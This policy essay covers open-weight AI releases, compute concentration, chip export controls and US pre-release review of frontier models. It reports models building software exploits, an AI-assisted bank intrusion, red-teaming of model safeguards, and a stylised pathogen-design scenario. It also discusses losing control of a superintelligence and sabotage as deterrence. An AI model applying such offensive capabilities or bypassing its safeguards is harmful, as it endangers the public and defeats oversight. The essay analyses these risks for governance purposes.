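The effect of publishing model weights depends partly on how long defenders have had the same capability before everyone gets it. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or reverse-engineering one, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack alone. One takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this result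 as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and none had active defenders.

The research group Epoch AI found that open models trailed the best models of any kind in general capability by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap is six months. Their earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. They warn that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading closed developers don't always release their best systems. In June, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and calculated that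 GLM-5.2 was level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

Measuring a model's lag in months can be misleading, because a model four months behind may be slightly weaker or much weaker, depending on how much the best models improved in that time. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in the summer and found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but well short of the leading American models.

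The open models then improved again. AISI had cautioned that its figures could not predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber capability that closed models, above all Anthropic's Mythos Preview, made in April. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American frontier developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Research listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found a similar gap on a broader cyber index, with an October estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

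Those months help defenders only if they finish in time. In another October study, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the House committee describe the attacker's tool as an open-source Chinese program running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

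### What Beijing and Washington are deciding

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the Chinese government has more influence than anyone over whether such models continue to be published. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't yet decided how to balance them. Webster disagrees with observers who took Xi's statement as a commitment to publish regardless of the risk. Xi's next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed.

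The Chinese government has reasons to keep allowing open releases for now. They have won Chinese companies users, investment and prestige, and they undercut expensive American products. Chinese developers are also short of chips, so they would struggle to serve many customers themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the state already watches the platforms where they would have to organize. He finds a cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible reason for a change.

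There are signs of caution in China. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work, though it later published them. Analysts told Shen (2026) in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that tighter rules might be imminent, and the House committee cites reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

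The US federal government reviews new frontier models before release, in a nominally voluntary process. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the process exempts open-weight models from American companies. If so, it leaves out models that developers can't withdraw after release, as they can with closed models. One possible defence is that American open models have been weaker than the best closed ones, so they add less risk. That would stop being true if the government succeeded in getting American companies to publish better open models, which the Department of Energy already promotes through its Genesis Open Models Initiative.

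Some American companies are moving toward open-weight models for their own reasons. The start-up Thinking Machines launched one in July 2026, and Meta has introduced Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal device. Hedlin (2026) explains in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that open models appeal commercially because they are often cheaper, and because businesses and researchers can adapt them to particular tasks while keeping private data on systems they control.

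Price, prestige and national rivalry explain most decisions to publish model weights. Each decision may be sensible by itself, but together they are in effect a choice about who holds powerful AI. Even a developer that compared every alternative before publishing would not be making a fully deliberate decision, in the sense used here, because a later review could not change it.

### Who depends on the next release?

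Many governments outside the United States and China are building on American or Chinese models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* draws on an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions, 50 of which are building language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 23 use an existing open-weight model for at least part of the work.

Open weights let these countries have a national AI system without paying to train one from scratch. They also give some protection from foreign pressure, since no supplier can switch off a model that runs on a ministry's own servers. But a model from 2026 will soon be outdated, and the ministry will depend on foreign developers for its successor, and perhaps also for tools, support and cloud services. Sharma compares the Chinese strategy of giving the weights away and selling the products around them to the way Huawei sold telecoms equipment.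 The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that Europeans who adopt Chinese models uncritically replace one dependency with another.

The House committee found that new licences already require some large commercial users of Chinese models to negotiate separate terms. A developer can also stop publishing the weights of its best models at any time. According to the data behind Epoch AI's estimate, Alibaba offers several of its Qwen models only through its own service, while the weights of others are free to download. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, raises the prospect of such a change and its implications for AI sovereignty.

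American companies depend on Chinese models too. The House committee took evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and found that Chinese open models are widely used across the economy, though much of that use is hard to track. The committee notes that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment years after the first official warning. Replacing a model may be cheaper than replacing a phone mast, but someone must first identify where it is being used.

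### Could export controls or a ban still work?

A government can act before a developer publishes a model's weights, while the developer still has the only copies. Afterwards, the government can restrict what organizations do with the model but can't delete every copy. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Obvious candidates are the chips developers need for training and the companies that host large models for others.

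Governments have so far been wary of controlling open weights. The Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion applied export controls only to the weights of closed models. An article in Just Security argues that controls on open weights would be porous and would reduce US influence. A separate Just Security article doubts that export controls can determine who leads in AI, though it accepts that those on chip-making equipment still impose real costs and delays.

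The unilateralist's curse gives a rough idea of what a partial ban could do. In the earlier example, five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous model. If one country's law stops three of them, the chance that at least one such model is published falls from 41 to 19 per cent for one generation of models. But if the other two face the same decision in each of five generations, that chance rises to about 65 per cent. A ban by one country therefore mostly delays publication, and the delay helps more if defenders use it well.

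Uren (2026) was premature in thinking, in June, that advances in open models had made the debate over withholding Mythos moot and that it was already too late for such measures in cybersecurity. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2 and found it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. By the House committee's account, the gap in building exploits had mostly closed by September, so withholding Mythos Preview had gained roughly five months.

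A broader ban would need the agreement of at least the United States and China. Hedlin thinks this is a reason for the United States to publish more model weights. If both countries had frontier open models, each would be giving up something comparable. If only China made good open models, an American proposal to restrict them would look like an attempt to cripple a competitor. But following his advice would also mean that, until the two countries agreed, more developers could publish a dangerous model.

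### Are model weights speech?

In the United States, a ban might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the nearest precedent, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. Export rules at the time required permission from the State Department, which refused. He sued, and a district court held that both the paper and the source code were speech, according to an article in Lawfare.

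Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody can read a trillion numbers and learn what their author meant. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* concludes that weights generally express nothing and that the government may restrict them because of what they do. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code.

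Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, leans the other way. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he called the First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI and urged lawyers to look for good test cases. He thinks the fact that these are *language* models should matter a great deal. A court might also protect what people produce with the weights but not the weights themselves.

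In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it an open question whether model weights are protected speech, and recommends designing any licensing system as if they were. In other areas where officials license speech, American courts have required a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. Those requirements would be useful even if weights turned out not to be speech, because they would make it harder for an official to block a release for political reasons.

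The Chinese government doesn't face this obstacle. Webster has no doubt that it could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. These companies publish the strongest open models, and their government could end the practice more easily than any other.

### A trade between secrecy and openness

Some proposals fall between banning open weights and leaving each developer to decide alone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of release, in which a model's openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. This would reduce the unilateralist's curse by making developers' judgments more alike, but any mistake in the assessment would also spread to everyone who relied on it.

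*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, 2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes a bargain with the leading American developers. These developers want a safe harbour that would protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. The paper proposes granting it to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. American open releases are currently irregular, which makes them hard for other businesses to plan around. Regular releases would let many hosting companies compete on price, as they already do with Chinese models.

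This proposal comes closer to a deliberate choice than the alternatives, because Congress would have to pass it and the evaluation would come before the weights were irreversibly published. Its weakness is the schedule. A company that must release a model by a certain date has a reason to want an easy test, and so does a government eager to compete with China, so the evaluators would need the power to delay the release past the deadline.

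### Do open weights guarantee pluralism?

Publishing a model's weights creates lasting copies, and a future central authority could not be sure of finding them all. Thousands of organizations can keep a capable model that nobody can take from them or secretly alter. But they need more than a model to defend themselves, so a release does not by itself move the world permanently towards pluralistic security.

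Old weights lose much of their importance as newer systems appear. This is clearest in cybersecurity, where an attack stops working once users install the fix, and defenders with better models can find the remaining flaws first. However, knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen doesn't go out of date when a better model arrives, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. An old open model can therefore be too weak to protect its owner and still be dangerous if misused.

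Running the best models also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte each, the weights alone fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory, and a high-end consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes could hold about 1 per cent of them. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity.

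Most users who lack the hardware to run a large published model can rent it. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less. But while a lone attacker may need only one cheap run, a hospital network or a small country has to keep checking all its systems. Whoever owns the most hardware can also run far more copies of the same published model than others can.

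Ball thinks open weights could even lead to central control. He argues that if nobody can earn back the cost of training a model that competitors get for free, private investors will stop funding them and the state will end up providing AI as "digital public infrastructure". The International Center for Law & Economics replies that this misunderstands how markets create value, and prefers a mix of open and proprietary models. The evidence doesn't yet favour Ball, since developers are still publishing weights and investors are still funding closed models, but his scenario is possible if open models catch up completely.

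Publishing model weights gives the world a permanent minimum of shared capability that no government can easily take away. It doesn't limit how far ahead the best-equipped actor can get. An authority that wanted central control could ignore the weights already published and concentrate on the chips and data centres that people need to train and run newer models.

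## Does concentrated computing power lead to centralized security?

Nobody can download a data centre, and most of the world's AI chips are in one country and belong to a handful of companies.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself. The estimates rely mainly on customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so most cross a border before anyone uses them. The American share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimates. China has about 18 per cent of the chips, but they are weaker on average, partly because of American export controls.

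*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites an earlier count that put almost three-quarters of known computing clusters in the United States in May 2025. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds, because little is public about China's data centres. Customs records have a different weakness, since they can miss smuggled goods. Even so, the two methods agree closely on the American share.

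Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI bases these estimates mostly on chip sellers' revenue. It divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, then runs the calculation many times with different assumptions and takes the median. The ownership figures for Chinese companies leave out smuggled chips. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts each into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

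### A supply chain with few gates

The factories are even more concentrated than the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists two other chokepoints. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the finest circuits.

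Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of the most advanced processor production. It multiplied estimated chip sales by the amount of each component in a chip, then compared the result with total supply. It derived processor supply from TSMC's revenue and wafer prices, memory supply from Micron's estimates of the market, and packaging supply from analysts' figures, since TSMC doesn't publish its own. A government could therefore ration AI chips by restricting memory or packaging with less harm to other industries than if it restricted advanced processors, which are also used in products such as smartphones.

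No single government controls all these gates, and China has some leverage. It supplies more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use and has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

### What compute lets its holder do

Whoever holds enough compute can train the strongest models. Frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. This lead fades unless the owner keeps buying chips. Epoch AI found that, for recent generations of leading chips, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model a developer trained on it was 3.9 years.

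Whoever holds more compute can also run more copies of a model at once. This matters more as models do the work of programmers and researchers on their own. The world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Raw compute understates the growth because the number of agents that chips can run also depends on their memory and the links between them.

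Owners of compute can monitor how others use it. A cloud company knows who rents its chips and how many they rent. If it also runs the model for the customer, it can inspect the requests, even if the model is open-weight. But it can't see what organizations do on their own machines, and a company that rents out bare hardware may have neither the right nor the technical means to read its customers' data.

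Finally, the holder can deny access. A cloud company can close an account, and a government can block chip exports. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It partly loosened the rules later that year.

China's government now also keeps some chips out. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At the end of 2025, China had roughly two million H100-equivalents of compute. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile would have increased that total by nearly a third.

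American controls on hardware also have a large gap. They restrict the delivery of chips to China, but Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers can generally rent the same chips in other countries, subject to checks on their identity and intended use. The American government could try to close this gap but has so far mostly chosen not to.

### Why five owners are not one authority

The companies that own most of the compute are competitors, and none of them can tell another whom to serve. If Google turns away a customer it suspects of planning an attack, the customer can try Amazon or Oracle. Unless the companies share their suspicions, the least careful one decides whether the customer gets compute, much as the least cautious developer decides whether a dangerous model becomes public.

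The companies that build the leading models often rent their chips from other companies. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, whose own models compete with Anthropic's. The owners also bought some of their chips for purposes other than security. Google and Meta use many of theirs to choose advertisements and recommend posts.

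Computing capacity gives someone control over security only when they have the authority to give all its owners the same order and enforce it. Even a government may lack that authority over a data centre on its own soil. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where companies have their headquarters with where they operate. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. The report concludes that neither a company's headquarters nor its activities in a country are enough to give that country's government control.

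If an American company runs a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government could cut off its electricity, and the American government could give orders to the company or block replacement chips. Either government might be able to shut the data centre down, but neither could easily keep it running against the other's wishes.

The United States comes closest to having authority over the world's compute, because most of the chips are on its territory and belong to its companies. Its officials already decide which foreign buyers may have the best chips, but they have no comparable system for deciding which Americans may use them. Concentration makes such a system easier to set up, because officials would have to deal with a few large companies instead of thousands of small ones. The system would still depend on those companies having a legal duty to obey or strong reasons to cooperate.

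### A thousand copies against one

Suppose an attacker runs one copy of a model and a defender runs 1,000 copies of the same model. Both search a program with 200 serious flaws. Each copy searches independently and needs 1,000 days on average to find a given flaw, so the defender's copies together need an average of one day. The attacker can use any flaw he finds before users install the fix.

| Defender's copies | Days users take to install a fix | Flaws the attacker finds in time, on average |
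|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 6.1 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.2 |

The extra copies protect the defender against most of the flaws. But once there are a thousand copies, doubling the number adds almost no protection, while getting users to install fixes twice as fast roughly halves what the attacker gains. The example also favors the defender by leaving out that a published fix can show an attacker where to look. That the defender's copies all miss the same flaws matters little here, because the attacker's copy misses them too. An attacker with a different model would be more dangerous.

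Now suppose the attacker uses his single copy to help make a pathogen and secretly releases it once. Infections double every three days, and doctors notice the outbreak after 30 days, when it has reached about a thousand people. A thousand copies of the model design a vaccine in an hour, compared with ten days for a single copy, but testing and manufacturing still take 90 days, so the vaccine arrives around day 120. If nothing slowed the outbreak, infections would exceed the world's population on day 99, after 33 doublings.

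The defender's thousand copies saved ten days, which was not enough. They can find a software flaw by reading code they already have, but they can't detect an infection that no doctor or sensor has recorded. They would have helped more if wastewater sensors had picked up the virus on day 12, when 16 people had it, or if a DNA supplier had used them to screen the original order. If the attacker had to rent his single copy from a cloud company, that company's power to monitor him might help more than all the defender's copies.

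### The case for compute security

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way for rival states to control dangerous AI without a world government. They think AI chips could play the role that uranium played for nuclear weapons. States that secured uranium could enforce rules on others and limit the spread of those weapons.

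Their plan combines deterrence between great powers, nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, and competitiveness at home. The nonproliferation part has three components. For compute security, governments would track high-end chips and prevent smuggling by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building location features into the chips. Information security would protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft. AI companies would screen requests for signs of misuse, as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens.

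The deterrence part rests on a threat of sabotage. A state that rushes to build superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control, which may leave its rivals at its mercy. Either outcome gives rivals a reason to wreck the project first, by hacking into it or even bombing the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend clear steps of escalation, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities.

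If the plan worked, the great powers would have a form of pluralistic security, with each able to stop the others. To a country without its own chips, the arrangement would look much more like centralized security run by foreign governments.

The plan has strengths, as it relies on states' own interests, and controls on hardware have held China back. But those controls affect people who need many chips far more than people who need a few. The weights of Kimi K3, the large open model described earlier, would fit in the memory of 35 H100s at one byte per parameter, though running it well takes more. Through the end of 2025, smugglers moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China, with a median estimate of 660,000. A terrorist group using 35 H100s would need less than one part in 18,000 of that median. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that this is why they also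 want to protect weights and screen requests, but neither measure can stop someone who runs a published model on their own machine.

Features that report a chip's location might make smuggling harder. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and reports that American policymakers are increasingly interested in checking where chips are. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* examines whether such checks are feasible and worth the cost. Even perfect checks would not show who is using a chip or why, so a banned user could still rent one in an approved data centre through an intermediary. Hendrycks and colleagues class location firmware as a "tame" problem, meaning one with a clear technical solution, and the enforcement of export controls as a "wicked" one.

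Deterrence has a similar problem, because a data centre that trains a superintelligence may look from outside much like one that serves a chatbot. Rivals could sabotage a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one, and a strike on another nuclear power's territory could start a war. The strategy lists defining escalation thresholds as another wicked problem. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* discusses the further risk that data centres placed abroad may be attractive targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

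### Could other countries break the concentration?

China has the strongest motive to make its own chips, but it is far behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output might be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028, even though the company plans much better chips. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

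In the longer run, American controls could undermine themselves by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers a domestic market. Beijing may be holding back the H200s in Hong Kong to protect that market. If China had a complete supply chain, the United States and its allies could no longer decide alone who gets advanced chips. Current estimates suggest this won't happen before 2028, unless China finds another source of memory.

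Other governments are trying to attract data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of these projects and found that the speed of construction mattered most. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest, and Germany ranks lowest because its projects take longest. The ranking could change quickly, since a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth place.

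The existing gap is much larger than the ranking suggests. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. France and Australia plan gigawatt-scale projects, but these will at best match what the industry's leaders built years earlier. America's largest technology companies were on course to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, or 2 per cent of American GDP. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts the Manhattan Project's share at 0.4 per cent. Few national programmes can compete with that spending, and a government that hosts foreign-owned chips doesn't fully control them.

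Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to pool their land, electricity, capital and supply chains instead of competing alone. This would spread the chips among more countries. Pluralistic security would also depend on each member being able to use its share without the others' permission.

### Would training across many sites help?

Training a model at several sites could also weaken central control. Each site trains on part of the data, and the sites regularly exchange updates to produce a single model. Exchanging updates less often makes slow connections usable, though it may reduce the quality of the training.

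Limited electricity gives developers a reason to work this way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 could need two million chips and nine gigawatts of power, and expected power to be the main constraint on growth. A company that can't get nine gigawatts at one site may be able to get one gigawatt at each of nine sites.

Training across nine sites would make sabotage harder, because no single strike would end the project, and it would weaken the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. But it would not spread power unless independent owners trained together, rather than one company owning all nine sites. Ten countries with 1 per cent of the world's compute each could together match China's share if they agreed on what to build and trusted one another with the result. They would still have to buy most of their chips from the same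 few suppliers.

### Does cheaper AI undo the advantage?

The cost of using AI is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. On average, that price fell 47 per cent each quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

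The price users pay to reach a given test score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. These figures don't measure the cost of training a model or completing a real project. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, suspected that prices have fallen partly because investors are subsidizing users while AI companies lose money. Another reader expected the cost of finished work to fall more slowly, since it includes retries and human checks.

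Ownership of chips has become more concentrated even as AI has become cheaper. The five largest owners' share rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while AI prices fell sharply. Lower prices also don't change the balance between attacker and defender when both can buy as much as they can afford. If each side's budget buys 13 times as much after a year, the defender in the earlier example still runs 1,000 copies for every one the attacker runs.

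But some attacks need only a fixed amount of work, however much compute the defender has. Suppose the AI work needed to help design a pathogen costs $1 million today, which only a wealthy group could pay. At the average rate of decline, it would cost about $77,000 after one year and less than $6,000 after two.

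## How do security partnerships give a government control over AI release?

No American law requires companies to get government approval before releasing an AI model. Yet in June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two best models after an order from the Commerce Department, and two weeks later OpenAI held back a new model because officials asked it to.

This control grew out of cooperation. When a developer gives government testers early access to its models or sells AI to the military, officials come to expect similar access next time. If the developer later refuses, they can penalize it under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as export controls.

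### Testing by agreement

The first agreements date from 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI began working with the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of an executive order by President Joe Biden. Donald Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre that later assessed GLM-5.2. Observers expected it to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but it kept testing models. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs to reflect the administration's priorities.

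The agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so evaluators can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the testing can happen on classified systems.

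All this depends on developers' agreement, and nothing in NIST's description gives CAISI a veto over a release. But once officials are used to seeing models early, they will notice when a developer withholds one. Sources at leading developers also described a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps" in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

### A contract dispute

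Defence contracts give officials a different kind of influence, because the government is a customer that can go elsewhere. In February 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, fell out over the military's use of Anthropic's models after the company tried to negotiate the terms of its contract to supply AI on classified systems. The department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers it considers a danger to its systems, and the administration defended the designation in court.

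A company that loses a government contract loses one customer, but a security designation can also drive away others, especially firms that sell to the military themselves. In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. He is certain that OpenAI took note. OpenAI almost certainly knew about the dispute, but the timing doesn't show that fear shaped its terms, because it also stood to gain business from a rival's trouble.

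The government also needs the developers. A national security directive described in Axios' *AI+ Government* set deadlines for buying and deploying AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. Officials who have to meet those deadlines can't risk a dispute with every supplier at once.

### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous. It gave selected organizations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. A private company was therefore deciding who could defend themselves with the strongest tool available, and no law gave officials a say in that decision.

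Officials soon wanted control over AI releases. Anthropic says it spent the ten weeks before the end of June working with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the security agencies as they developed a new policy. The policy became an executive order, which Trump nearly didn't sign.

The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on May 21. It cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review could turn into licensing and cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order he had been due to sign.

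Trump's side was divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted him to sign the order. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged Trump to go further and make testing of advanced models mandatory.

The draft gave the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein note that developers recently released six models in three months. At that rate, evaluators would be examining about six models at a time with 90-day reviews, and about two with 30-day reviews. On June 2, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit. Politico called the shorter period the industry's "latest victory", according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after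 delay* (2026).

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own computers. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

Under Section 3 of the order, which covers new models, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" using classified tests of its cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic had selected the partners.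 The public gets access after the partners do, and the order doesn't limit how long the public may have to wait.

Because the threshold depends on cyber capabilities, it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was only mediocre at hacking. This is an odd gap if officials want to control the most dangerous capabilities, since pathogens are harder to defend against than software flaws.

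In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the NSA's role a significant choice because it puts an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial products. The order doesn't name CAISI, which had the testing agreements and the experience, though the people to consult include the head of CAISI's parent institute. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, reports suggested that some officials had wanted the traditional national security agencies to take charge.

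Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer doesn't affect the powers that agencies already have by law, which section 5(a) leaves intact. Under section 5(c), the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer who believed that the voluntary process had become compulsory couldn't sue under the disclaimer and would have to show that officials had broken some other law.

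Such general provisions are routine in executive orders, so they are not evidence of a hidden plan. But they mean the disclaimer could not protect anyone from a department with other powers. Ropes & Gray warned that the voluntary arrangements might become "de facto compliance expectations". Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department gave developers a strong reason to comply.

### Nineteen days without Fable

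Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

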